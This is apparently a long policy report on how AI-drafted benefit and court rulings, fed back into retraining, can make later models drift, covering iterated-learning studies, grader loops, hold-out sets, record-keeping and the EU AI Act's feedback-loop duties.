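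Suppose each officer in a series starts out thinking there is a 70% chance that the "good cause" rule is strict and a 30% chance that it is lenient. An officer refuses 80% of sick-child appeals under the strict rule and 20% under the lenient rule. Each new officer sees one ruling by the previous officer and updates those probabilities. The officer then picks one of the two rules at random, using the updated probabilities, and decides the next appeal under it.

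The first officer knows that the rule is lenient. The second has a 48% chance of adopting the strict rule, the third 63% and the fifth 69%. The chance settles at 70%, the officers' starting assumption, and would also have settled there if the first officer had known the rule was strict. Showing each officer three rulings instead of one would slow the drift, giving the second officer only a 25% chance of adopting the strict rule, but the chain would still end at 70%.

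The outcome can be more extreme if learners always choose the likelier rule. If each officer sees two rulings, one who sees a grant and a refusal would always default to the strict rule, and officers in the chain would then apply that rule 90% of the time. Many systems reduce randomness when they generate text, which similarly favours the outputs that are already most probable under the model.

The officers in the example learn only from the previous officer's rulings. Real officers also read statutes and meet claimants, which would affect the outcome. Language models are also not ideal statistical learners, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) acknowledges. That study deliberately runs such chains to reveal a model's assumptions. In principle, a developer could use a similar test to see which way a drafting model leans before an agency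 adopts it.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the theory in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* with two language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have about seven billion parameters each. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, which became the training data for the next generation. They started every generation from the same original model, so only the generated text could carry a change forward.

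One study measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It also rose and then fell when the first texts came from artificially regular grammar, which makes it less likely that the early rise came only from the models cleaning up messy data.

Guo and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing the training texts. Keeping all of them produced the rise and fall, and discarding a random 30% did not sustain the consistency. The consistency lasted only when they kept the 70% that scored best on tests of whether a reader could recover the meaning. They interpret this as evidence that successive learners simplify language and that a need to communicate stops them from simplifying it too far.

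Legal drafts might also become more regular over several model versions before losing distinctions that officers need. A manager who saw the early improvement could reasonably conclude that retraining was working. But the experiment measured sentence structure, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly a model's judgments about sick children would change.

### When people and models confirm each other

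People can contribute to drift by treating a model's opinion as independent when it partly repeats their own. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop in which a model learns people's beliefs, repeats them with added confidence, and then learns from the people it has influenced.

In one mathematical model, a single AI system and many people all try to estimate the same quantity. The people make their own noisy observations and do not talk to each other. They tell the AI what they believe, and it combines their answers and reports the result back. Each person treats that report as new evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinion. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI learns from their inflated confidence in the next round.

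The outcome depends on trust. Let *h* be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and *k* the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 0.1 means treating a belief as a tenth as precise as its holder claims. For *n* people, the group eventually finds the truth if

*nhk* ≤ 1

Above that threshold, the group will never settle on the truth. Each person's own evidence grows by a fixed amount per round, while the recycled confidence multiplies, so an early mistake soon outweighs everything people learn later.

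An agency with 100 officers reaches the threshold when both weights are 0.1. If the officers gave the AI half as much weight, the product would fall to 0.5 and they would eventually correct their mistakes. With fixed weights, larger groups would lock in more easily, but Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each opinion less weight as the group grows. Officers who knew that the model had learned from them could also discount its agreement.

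The researchers then simulated the loop with language models in every role. A hundred agents held opinions on a controversial question from the online forum Reddit, and in each round they consulted an "authority" that had access to all their opinions. On all four questions, the agents ended up close together near one extreme. In one run, they started on both sides of the question, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds they had gathered around 0.9, without being instructed to move that way. But every agent was a copy of the same small model, so the result may reflect how that model responds to authority more than how people do.

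Their evidence from real users is weaker. They analysed WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 ChatGPT conversations spanning about a year, and measured the variety of moral, political or religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. It also took a downward turn at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

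A change in who used the service or what they used it for could explain part of this pattern. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they do not yet know why variety dropped at the updates. The study measured what people wrote about, so it cannot show whether their judgements changed. An agency could run a better test, because it knows who used which version and can compare their decisions on similar appeals.

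### Models that grade the next model

AI developers create a similar loop on purpose when they use one model's judgements to train another. A well-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced in 2022. The "constitution" is a list of written principles. The original method has five main steps:

1. The developer writes the principles. For example, one might ask the model to avoid harmful or unethical answers.
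2. The model answers a question, criticises its own answer under one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.
3. The improved model writes two answers to each of many further questions.
4. A model reads each pair alongside a principle and chooses the better answer.
5. The developer trains a scoring model on these choices and then adjusts the answering model to earn higher scores.

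People write the principles, but a model interprets them in thousands of cases. Suppose the developer of a drafting model uses the principle "give fair weight to the claimant's circumstances". In 1,000 close pairs of drafts, careful people would choose the stricter draft 500 times, but the grading model chooses it 530 times. The next drafting model learns from these choices to be slightly stricter. If the developer then uses that model as the next grader, it might choose the stricter draft 550 times. The principle's wording would stay the same, so an outsider who read only the written principles would see no change.

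In this loop, the fresh human share is the comparisons people make themselves. It may be smaller than the developer believes because, as Kolt and colleagues point out, people hired to label data sometimes pass the work to AI models. They also warn that if language models used for legal tasks have an anti-consumer bias, training later models on their output could intensify it. They base this prediction on a plausible mechanism and do not measure how fast the bias would grow.

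A grader may also favour text from a model related to it, a concern researchers had raised by 2025. This concern applied to Guo and colleagues, whose quality filter used a larger LLaMA model to score text from a smaller one. They repeated the check with Flan-T5-XL, which is from a different family from both models they were testing, and the filter still helped, so family favouritism did not explain that result. But the check covered tests of whether a text communicates its meaning, which leave a grader less room for preference than judging whether a ruling is fair.

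Their experiment is also some of the clearest evidence that generated text can carry a change from one model to the next. Each generation started from the same original model, but the change still occurred because the training data had changed. By the same logic, a developer who goes back to an old, trusted model to remove drift may reintroduce it by fine-tuning that model on recent AI-assisted rulings.

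### Case law for AI systems

General principles leave a grader so much room for interpretation that some researchers want AI systems to follow past decisions as well. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested this on decisions about whether to remove comments from Reddit communities and on ratings of how toxic social media posts are. Their system retrieves similar past cases, a person or a language model selects the ones that apply, and the outcomes of those cases determine the new decision.

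One study compared decisions based on precedents with decisions based on written guidelines, using three Reddit communities and two demographic groups. Precedents made decisions significantly more accurate for four of the five groups, where accuracy meant agreement with the group's own judgements. The gains were 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people selected the precedents and 20.8 to 32.9 when a language model did. The gains were significant only when the selected precedents were binding, not when people could look at them and then decide as they liked.

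Binding precedents of this kind could stop a bias from accumulating. If every new model has to follow the same stored human decisions, a model with a one-point bias stays about one point away from them and does not add its bias to its predecessor's. But if the community's standard moves by ten points, the system will be ten points out of date until somebody replaces the old cases. Chen and Zhang treat past judgements as a reliable source of truth, in line with stare decisis, but acknowledge that a community's norms change as its members do. Their tests covered accuracy, the number of cases retrieved and the effect of making those cases binding, but did not follow a community as its norms changed.

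The risk of drift also depends on whether the system adds its own decisions to the store. If it starts with 1,000 human decisions and adds 1,000 of its own each month, 90% of the precedents will be its own after nine months. Drift can then resume, with the added authority of case law.

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) focuses more on who chooses the values. Abiri argues that a private company's constitution lacks democratic legitimacy because the company makes political choices on behalf of people who had no say in them. Abiri proposes AI courts and a constitution drafted by the public through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. All leading models in a country would use this constitution in training.

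A public process would address value drift that nobody chose, since a country could debate a change and adopt it openly. It would have less effect on drift in how models interpret the constitution's wording. A constitution can require "fairness" for twenty years while successive graders apply that word more and more strictly. Abiri accepts that Constitutional AI does little to explain individual decisions, and presents the proposal as a thought experiment that assumes the training method works as its developers claim.

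In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) connects the two approaches through legal philosophy. Caputo argues that alignment, the effort to make AI models follow human values, has the same structure as judging, with training data in the role of precedent. In both, past decisions may support several answers to a new question, so the decision-maker also needs values to choose between them. Caputo discusses written principles alongside Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges should interpret law through its underlying principles, and past cases alongside Cass Sunstein's theory that law develops by analogy.

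Drift could affect either approach. A model's reading of an abstract word in a principle can change, and small steps from one analogy to the next can add up to a large change. For example, a model might refuse a parent's appeal because another adult lived in the home, then another because a grandparent lived next door, and later one because a friend lived in the same town. Each ruling resembles the one before it, but officers would probably reject the last ruling if they compared it with the first.

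In a footnote, Caputo mentions a doctrine from civil-law countries, *jurisprudence constante*, that could reduce the influence of early mistakes. Under this doctrine, a single decision has little force, but a long series of similar decisions becomes almost as binding as precedent. For an AI system, the decisions would also have to be independent of one another, since a drafting model could produce 50 matching refusals in a morning.

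### Telling drift from progress

A change that nobody planned is not necessarily bad. Common-law judges have often changed the law through many small decisions, without any one judge having to intend the result. If AI-assisted rulings gradually become more lenient toward parents with sick children, the agency may have lost control of its standard or learned something.

The trend may not show which of these happened. Suppose one agency's standard never changes, but each retraining adds a one-point bias towards granting appeals. A second agency has an unbiased model, but its officers suddenly start to think it should grant five points more. At λ = 0.8, both models move by 1 point after the first retraining, 1.8 after the second and 2.4 after the third, and both settle at 5. Hardt shows that, in a steady system, two successive changes are enough to calculate how strongly a model influences its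 own data. Here the second change is 0.8 times the first. This correctly gives λ = 0.8 for both agencies but does not distinguish the bias from the new standard.

Decisions that officers make without the model distinguish the two agencies. In such decisions, officers in the first agency still grant appeals at the old rate, while the rate in the second has already risen by five points. This comparison is less reliable if officers have absorbed the model's habits.

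Even an accurate comparison with the unassisted standard shows only that the model has moved away from what competent people would decide today. Those people may share a prejudice, and some moral progress begins as a departure from what most of them think. Qiu and colleagues give slavery as an example of a harmful belief that can become locked in, and for much of history a system that reproduced respectable opinion would have helped to preserve it.

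In such cases, the reasons for a change are a better test than its popularity, if somebody can challenge them. When a court changes the law openly, it can explain what was wrong with the old rule, losing parties can attack the explanation, and a higher court or legislature can reverse the change. A model can also produce a convincing explanation, so having one proves little. It matters more whether the explanation identifies a fact or value that people can examine, and whether they still find it convincing after hearing from those who lose by the change.

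Suppose officers working without AI had always been harder on fathers than on mothers who missed a review because of a sick child, and successive models came to treat both parents alike. An audit would show the models moving further from the officers' standard every year, just as it would if the models were becoming arbitrary. But the agency could defend this change by arguing that a child's illness keeps either parent at home. If an appeal court accepted that argument in a published judgment, the court would have chosen the new standard, and a later court could reconsider it.

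## Safeguards in data and retraining

An agency can tell drift from a deliberate change only if it knows which past rulings its model influenced. Signed rulings don't show this, so a developer who wants to study, down-weight or remove AI-assisted rulings can't find them.

### A record for every ruling

The basic remedy is to record, for each ruling, whether staff used AI, what task they used it for, which version of the model it was, and whether a later decision reversed the ruling. Joan Marlow's record would show that version 3 drafted the whole ruling, that the officer changed one date, and that no later decision has reversed it. The agency should also keep the unedited draft, because nobody can measure how much officers change without it.

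What the AI did in a ruling matters as much as whether it was used. In Shenzhen, the judge reaches a result before the system drafts the reasons, so a developer could treat the result as evidence of human judgment and give the reasons less weight. If the ruling were labelled only "AI used", the developer would have to keep or discard both.

The version number helps the agency correct mistakes. If the agency discovers that version 3 misread a regulation from March to June, it can list every ruling that version drafted, reopen the refusals and leave all the listed rulings out of the next training run. Without version numbers, somebody would have to read four months of rulings to find the mistakes.

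In *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) similarly argue for recording a ruling's date, jurisdiction and any later rulings that supersede it. In their view, this work is not intrinsically difficult but takes persistence, coordination and careful annotation, and some courts still publish poor scans. An agency's own software can log the model version with almost no effort. Reversals are harder to record because the appeal court usually uses a different computer system, so somebody has to match its cases to the agency's.

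The record also has to show how a case ended. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) closes some audits because the taxpayer did not answer its letters. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the IRS grouped these with audits that confirmed an error, counting both as audits that changed the tax bill. One IRS division used past results to plan new audits, so it could end up selecting people likely to ignore letters rather than people likely to underpay. Marlow's agency would make the same mistake if it filed "claimant did not reply" under "refused".

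These records will have gaps. An officer who pastes a file into an outside chatbot leaves no trace in the agency's log, and self-reports are unreliable, as the federal judges' survey showed. If a label makes a ruling count for less, officers have a reason to leave it off, even if the law requires it. An officer who copies a sentence from the Marlow ruling without opening the drafting tool will produce a ruling marked "no AI". Logging which earlier rulings each officer opened would catch some of this indirect influence.

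Running an AI detector over the archive later is a poor substitute. Even a fairly good detector fails when most rulings come from the model, which is when the agency most needs it. For example, a detector might catch 80% of model-written rulings and wrongly flag 10% of human ones. In an archive of 9,000 model-written and 1,000 human rulings, discarding everything it flags would leave 1,800 model-written rulings and 900 human ones, so two-thirds of the remaining archive would still come from the model. If the proportions were reversed, the developer would discard 900 human rulings to remove 800 model-written ones. A detector also can't identify which version of the model wrote a ruling.

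### Decisions without the model

Good records show where the model influenced rulings, but they add no independent evidence. To get such evidence, the agency can choose some of its appeals at random and give them to officers who do not see a draft. Researchers call these appeals a hold-out set.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea for medical risk scores. Its example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Doctors prescribe aspirin to women with high scores, so fewer of those women fall ill, and a score refitted on the results would underestimate the danger to similar women. The researchers would refit the score only on data from women whose doctors never saw one.

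They add that patients who had a score but no treatment cannot serve as a hold-out set. The same is true of cases where officers override the draft, because an officer noticed faults in those drafts and had already read them when deciding the case.

The number of unassisted decisions the agency needs depends on whether it wants to limit drift or detect it. Limiting drift depends on the unassisted share of rulings, 1 − λ. If each retraining adds half a point of bias, the total shift approaches 0.5/(1 − λ) points. To hold the shift to 2 points, the unassisted share must be at least 0.5/2, or 25%.

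An agency can randomly set aside less than a quarter of its caseload if officers who see drafts still decide some of those appeals for themselves. If they do so in a tenth of those appeals, the agency needs to set aside only about 17% of its caseload, because following the model in nine-tenths of the other 83% gives a λ of 0.75. But few agencies will know that share accurately, so setting aside a full quarter is safer.

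The agency could instead follow Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues and train each version only on the hold-out cases. The bias would then never pass from one version to the next, and the shift would stay at half a point however small the share. But with 250 unassisted rulings, chance alone typically moves the measured grant rate by about three points, and few of those rulings contain anything unusual.

Detecting drift depends on the number of cases. Say unassisted officers grant 60% of appeals and the agency wants to know whether officers with drafts grant only 55%. Researchers usually ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, and a 5% significance level, meaning a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of cases needed in each group is then

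*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An agency that decides 1,000 appeals a year, a quarter of them without AI assistance, would need about four years to detect this gap, even after accounting for the larger size of its assisted group.

In a better design, the model also drafts decisions for the unassisted appeals, but the officer doesn't see them. The agency can then compare the officer's decision with the model's on the same file, which removes the noise from comparing different claimants. The table assumes that officer and model disagree on 15% of files.

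| Gap in grant rates | Cases in each group, with different files | Cases in total, with hidden drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 115 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 | 470 |
| 60% and 58% | 9,490 | 2,940 |

Hidden drafts cut the time needed to detect a five-point gap to about two years. However, they measure how far the drafts have moved, not how much they influence officers, so an agency that wants to know the effect on claimants still needs to compare the two groups. As the bottom row shows, a small agency that keeps drift within two points by reserving a quarter of its appeals would wait almost twelve years for enough evidence to detect a drift of that size.

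All of this assumes the unassisted officers think independently, which is doubtful if they have spent years reading drafts. The agency can reduce the problem by switching off their search tool and giving them only the file, the regulations and any binding judgments.

### The fairness of a lottery

Under random assignment, chance decides which claimants get an officer with a draft. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, examine the same problem in medicine. They assume that an accurate score helps patients, so a doctor concerned only with the current patient should always use it. But if every doctor does so, retraining makes the score worse for later patients.

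Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that it is often unethical not to have a hold-out set, because a hold-out set confines the harm to a few people. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total harm need only grow in proportion to the population raised to the power of two-thirds. A population eight times as large would then suffer about four times the harm, or half as much per person. The same policy would therefore do more harm per person in a small tribunal.

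In benefit appeals, unlike in medicine, nobody knows beforehand which group is better off. If the AI drafts are five points too strict, claimants whose appeals are decided without them are better off. This uncertainty makes assigning drafts by lottery easier to defend at the start than once results come in. An agency that finds a five-point gap should correct the model and reopen the refusals before it collects more data.

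Chislett and colleagues also compare ways of choosing the group. A simple random sample is best statistically and does not single out any type of patient, but it includes people without their consent. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice but produces an unrepresentative sample. Among benefit claimants, people with lawyers might be quickest to ask for an officer working alone.

The agency could instead withhold the model from whole offices. Everyone in an office would get the same treatment, and officers would not carry habits between cases with the model and cases without it, but claimants would face what Chislett and colleagues call a postcode lottery. This design also needs more cases, because appeals from the same office resemble each other. If each office handles 200 appeals and differences between offices account for 1% of the variation in results, the number of cases needed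 per group rises from 1,530 to about 4,580.

Delay may matter more to a claimant than any of this. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that Canada's immigration department can assess the eligibility of simple visa files 87% faster with its model. The country's Auditor General found that family sponsorship files which a similar tool did not streamline were waiting unduly long. IRCC's *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023) responds that those files often need more work. That reason would not apply to files picked at random, which are as simple as the rest, so an agency that uses a lottery should move the chosen files to the front of the queue.

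The agency can also check these claimants' cases a second time. Once the officer has recorded a decision, the software reveals the hidden draft, and a senior officer reviews the file if the two disagree. The claimant can then benefit from anything useful in the draft, and the agency keeps the first decision as its independent evidence. If a draft saves an hour, deciding 250 appeals without one takes nearly seven more weeks of one officer's time a year, plus time for the reviews.

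### Blind cases in working systems

Canada's immigration department already runs a check of this kind on its visa system. Since 2018, a model has sorted visitor visa applications and approved the eligibility of the simplest, such as those from returning travellers. The model never refuses anyone, and an officer makes the final decision. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes how, each day, the department sent 10% of the applications approved by the model to officers who did not know it had approved them. Up to February 2020, the officers agreed with the model 99% of the time.

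These were the easiest files, so high agreement is unsurprising. For files outside the sample, the department told officers not to revisit an approval without new information, so λ is close to 1 for those files. The check also covers only approvals, so an agency like Marlow's, whose model drafts refusals, would have to test those as well.

The first Canadian models learned from applications that officers had approved between 2015 and 2017, before the tool existed to influence them. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* notes that the department updated the models in January 2022, after the tool had been approving files for more than three years. Nalbandian and the department both describe the blind files as a check on the model, not as its training data. The department has another safeguard against the feedback loop. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for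 processing applications*, staff vet the rules that its tools find in previously reviewed files before those rules are used, and the system cannot adopt new ones by itself.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, and refer those with the highest fraud risk to staff. According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff also receive a randomly chosen control group. They don't see risk scores and aren't told which requests the model picked. In 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. Without the control group, the department would have had outcomes only for people the model had flagged, which is the selective labels problem again.

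A fairness assessment with the same title, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff rejected the referred requests of both groups at equal rates. For some age groups, the model made more referrals and a smaller proportion of them were correct. The department decided to retrain the model. Referral delayed payment by a median of one day for requests that staff approved.

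With 1.4 million advances a year, DWP could fill a control group of 1,530 with about one request in 900. It retrains the model on past outcomes but does not state that these include the randomly selected control cases, and it withholds the model version and training data details from publication. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether DWP uses the control cases to correct the model or only to measure its performance.

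The IRS has gone further in separating models from past decisions. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), an audit by the tax agency's official watchdog, examined models that help choose which returns to audit. These models look for unusual patterns in current returns and do not learn from past audits. This keeps them from picking up old auditors' mistakes, but it also means that audit results do not correct the models' own errors. The watchdog recommended using those results to monitor and refine them. It also found that the IRS had no process for checking whether the models did better than the methods they replaced.

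One of those methods was sorting by hand. Automating it let the IRS move 14 staff to audits, which managers estimate could bring in an extra $26.1 million a year in tax assessments, or nearly $1.9 million per person. That gives some idea of what an agency gives up if it keeps experienced staff working without the model. Elsewhere, the IRS does audit a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. But GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) found that the agency had piloted an AI method for choosing audits without documenting key parts of the method.

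The randomised trial of pretrial risk scores also had judges work under a lottery. It covered 1,891 cases, fewer than the 3,060 needed to detect a five-point gap here, and it was designed to measure the scores' effect on decisions, not to supply data for retraining. Like the Canadian, British and American agencies' models, the scores came without written reasons, so experience with them can't show whether blind cases would stop the wording of rulings from drifting.

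### Choosing what the next version learns from

A developer with good records can weight each ruling to set how strongly it influences the next model. If only 5% of rulings are fresh, counting each of them 6.3 times gives them the same influence as a 25% share. On average, this restores the two-point limit on drift. But in an agency with 1,000 appeals a year, the next model then depends heavily on 50 rulings, and chance typically moves its grant rate by 1.7 points, compared with 0.8 points when there are 250 fresh rulings at normal weight.

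The developer can also reduce the weight of old rulings. In the earlier example, the model grants 40% of appeals when the standard has risen to 60%, with λ at 0.8. If the developer halves the weight of every older batch at each retraining, a gap of about 7 points remains after ten rounds. The gap would be 2.1 points if the model were trained on the latest rulings alone, and 17.5 if the developer kept a large archive at full weight. Halving the weights protects less against a bad year than a full archive does, since one year of mistaken refusals would pull the model halfway towards refusing everyone.

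Weighting by age also conflicts with weighting by AI use, because the oldest rulings may be out of date but are the only ones the model certainly didn't influence. A fixed formula can't resolve this. A ten-year-old ruling may still be current if the rule hasn't changed, while last year's ruling on clinic notes may already be obsolete, so someone who knows the law has to decide which subjects have changed.

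Overruled decisions are hard to remove cleanly from the training data. When an appeal court rejects the written-record rule, the developer can quickly find the rulings that cite Marlow's. But other officers will have copied the rule without citing anything, and a search for its wording will miss paraphrases. The court may also have rejected one sentence of a ruling and approved the rest, in which case deleting the whole document loses good reasoning. The searchable archive should keep all of these rulings, marked as overruled, since the old law may still govern old events.

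Developers also have to remove overruled decisions before training. Koenecke and colleagues note that models often retain some copyrighted text even after developers try to suppress it. Overruled decisions are unlikely to be easier to erase, so the developer would probably have to go back to a version of the model that was not trained on them.

Another option is regularisation, which adds a penalty during training to discourage unwanted models. Fybish and Susnjak describe how it slows retraining and prevents large jumps between versions. Hardt's penalty on large predictions can stabilise retraining even when the model's influence is strong, but it also changes where the model settles. With λ at 0.8, a standard of 60% and a penalty a quarter as strong as the ordinary loss, the model would end up granting 26.7% of appeals. The developer could multiply by 2.25 to recover the 60%, but would need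 to know λ to calculate that factor.

A penalty on distance from a trusted reference model avoids that distortion. At λ = 0.95 and with a half-point bias in the training data, the model would eventually drift by 10 points without a penalty. A penalty of the same strength as before, tied to a reference model that grants the correct 60%, limits the drift to 1.7 points. But if the standard later rises to 70%, even an unbiased model would settle at about 62%, because the penalty would hold it near the old standard until the agency replaced the reference model.

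Dissents and rare cases need protection when training data is cleaned. A dissent is a separate opinion by a judge who disagrees with the result, and it may contain the argument that persuades a later court. Keeping only winning arguments would remove dissents from the data, but a model trained on unlabeled dissents may produce drafts that present a rejected view as the law.

The simplest way to protect rare cases is to keep every past example, so that the flood exception isn't lost after a year without floods. The developer might also repeat those examples to give them more influence. Fybish and Susnjak report that a related technique, which resamples training data to better represent marginalised groups, may amplify the effects of wrong labels over time. If the agency has only one flood ruling and it is mistaken, repeating it ten times gives the mistake more influence.

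### Estimating λ from successive versions

An agency can also estimate the model's influence from its past versions, without a lottery. If the influence and the standard are both constant, the changes between three successive versions reveal λ, and Hardt shows that they reveal the standard too. The agency runs each version on the same set of test files and compares the grant rates. Suppose they are 40%, 44% and 47.2%. The first change is 4 points and the second is 3.2, so

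λ = 3.2/4 = 0.8

The second version learned from a mixture of fresh decisions at the unassisted standard, *P\**, and decisions that followed the first version:

44 = 0.2*P\** + 0.8 × 40

This gives *P\** = 12/0.2, or 60%. The developer could then stop retraining and set the model to 60% at once, instead of waiting for the gap to close.

The method takes almost no resources, but small errors ruin its estimates. If an unusual batch of training cases led the third version to grant 47.7% of appeals, the second change would be 3.7 points. The agency would then calculate a λ of 0.925 and conclude that competent officers would grant 93% of appeals. The formula also counts any constant bias in the training data as part of the officers' standard.

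It also fails if the standard changes. If the true standard is 60% when officers produce the second version's training data and 61% a year later, with λ still at 0.8, the three versions grant 40%, 44% and 47.4%. From the changes of 4 and 3.4 points, the agency would calculate a λ of 0.85 and a standard of 66.7%. If the standard had risen by four points instead of one, both changes would be 4 points. The agency would then calculate a λ of 1, and the formula for the standard would divide by zero. The agency can't tell from three grant rates how much of a change came from the model and how much from the officers.

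Fybish and Susnjak describe an automated method that separates change caused by a model from change caused by outside events. It deliberately misclassifies some incoming cases. To use it, a benefits agency would have to send officers drafts that it knew to be wrong, which would be hard to justify to the claimants concerned.

Having officers decide a random sample of appeals without AI is a more acceptable solution, because it measures the standard directly. In the example with the one-point rise, officers working alone now grant 61%. The model was 17 points from that standard before the last retraining and 13.6 points from it afterward, so λ is 13.6/17, or 0.8, which is correct. This estimate is also much less sensitive to error. With 250 unassisted appeals, the measured standard might easily be three points too high or too low, but the calculated λ would still be between 0.75 and 0.83.

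## Safeguards in courts and in law

An agency can keep better records and reserve blind cases on its own authority, but only courts and legislatures can change the legal force of a past ruling. They have long had ways to weaken bad rulings. Most newer rules on AI govern how judges use it, and few address what happens when developers train models on the resulting rulings.

### Old remedies against a trained model

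Suppose a court hears Joan Marlow's case in April and decides that the regulations never required a written record. The agency has to resume her payments. But it last retrained its drafting model in January, and unless somebody adds the judgment to the model's instructions, the model will keep producing refusals on the rejected ground until the following January. With 400 missed-review appeals a year, that could mean 300 such drafts over the nine months.

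In April 2026 a Quebec judge set aside the arbitral award because the invented cases it cited were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, according to BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026). The party that had lost the arbitration got its remedy, but databases may keep the text of the award, as with the withdrawn US opinions.

Distinguishing can even give a bad rule more influence. An officer who allows a flood victim's appeal will normally state the rule from the Marlow ruling and then explain the exception. Ten such rulings add ten statements of the rule to the corpus. A model trained on the full text may also learn the exception, but a search tool that returns only the closest passage could show the rule without the exception.

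Overruling is stronger, and software can apply it to search results. In Di Florio and colleagues' formal model, the precedents that bind a court depend on the date of the new case. A precedent stops being binding once a higher court, or the same court if it has the power to overrule itself, has decided a relevant case the other way. A search tool could run this test before displaying a ruling, if somebody had recorded each case's court, date, result and relevant facts. The test can't be run on an AI model that has already been trained on the ruling. The formal model also doesn't allow "anticipatory" overruling, in which a lower court abandons a precedent because it expects a higher court to do so. Until the higher court acts, lower courts have to keep adding to the rulings that follow the old rule.

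The per incuriam doctrine covers decisions that overlooked a binding authority, so it suits one kind of AI failure, in which a research tool leaves out the most important case. If 400 rulings overlooked the same regulation, a judge who finds it can discount them all at once, but a model trained on those rulings has learned from each one.

The doctrine fits invented authorities less well, because a judge who relies on a case that doesn't exist has not necessarily overlooked one that does. The Georgia order would qualify because it ignored binding precedent as well as citing an invented case. An order whose only fault was the invented case might not, unless courts extended the doctrine. Per incuriam also doesn't apply when a judge considered every authority but read "good cause" too strictly.

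A court can designate a ruling non-precedential when it issues it, with almost no effort. This stops a hurried ruling from binding later cases, but it doesn't keep the text out of training data. It may even leave models more exposed to errors, because other litigants have less reason to challenge a ruling that doesn't bind them. Courts usually print the status on the decision, so a developer could filter out non-precedential rulings. That would discard about six in seven decisions from US federal appeals courts, and every decision from an agency like Marlow's, whose rulings are all non-precedential.

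### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 8(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. It also covers similar help in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a system that drafts judgments as high-risk, even if it drafts only the reasoning or handles only small claims. It also classifies as high-risk a system that analyses the facts of a case and selects precedents for the judge. In a third example, which closely resembles the loop in this report, a system groups similar cases, finds earlier decisions and uses their outcomes to prepare text for the new ruling. The Commission would assess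 that system as a whole, although its grouping function alone might be exempt.

Some tools that influence later rulings are exempt from these duties. The Commission treats tools that search by keyword or area of law as ordinary search engines. It also exempts a case-law database that accepts questions in everyday language and summarises published decisions, because it considers these narrow procedural tasks. Yet a summary can make a ruling seem broader than it was, and the ranking of results affects which rulings a judge reads. The exemption for tools that only polish a judge's prose is easier to defend.

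The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, human involvement does not affect a system's class. A high-risk drafting tool therefore remains high-risk even if a judge signs the ruling. The guidelines are not binding, however, and will not be even after the Commission adopts them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively. An agency such as Marlow's isn't a court, so its model would more likely fall under Annex III's separate heading for essential services.

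### The duty on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems, but only those that continue to learn after their release. Developers must build these systems to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

Version 3 of the model at Marlow's agency stays the same for as long as officers use it, and then the developer trains version 4 on rulings that version 3 influenced. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes systems that continue to learn as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. On a plain reading, neither version does that, so paragraph 4 applies to neither. A regulator could argue that a series of versions is one system that keeps learning, but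 the recital's wording makes that argument hard to sustain.

The European Commission's *Article 10* partly fills the gap by requiring developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for possible bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. This duty applies to version 4 however it was trained. According to a related recital of the AI Act, historical data, which would include past rulings, can carry bias. But the examination covers only biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. A model that refuses everyone without a clinic note may treat people alike regardless of sex or nationality, so it is debatable whether its outdated standard counts as a bias.

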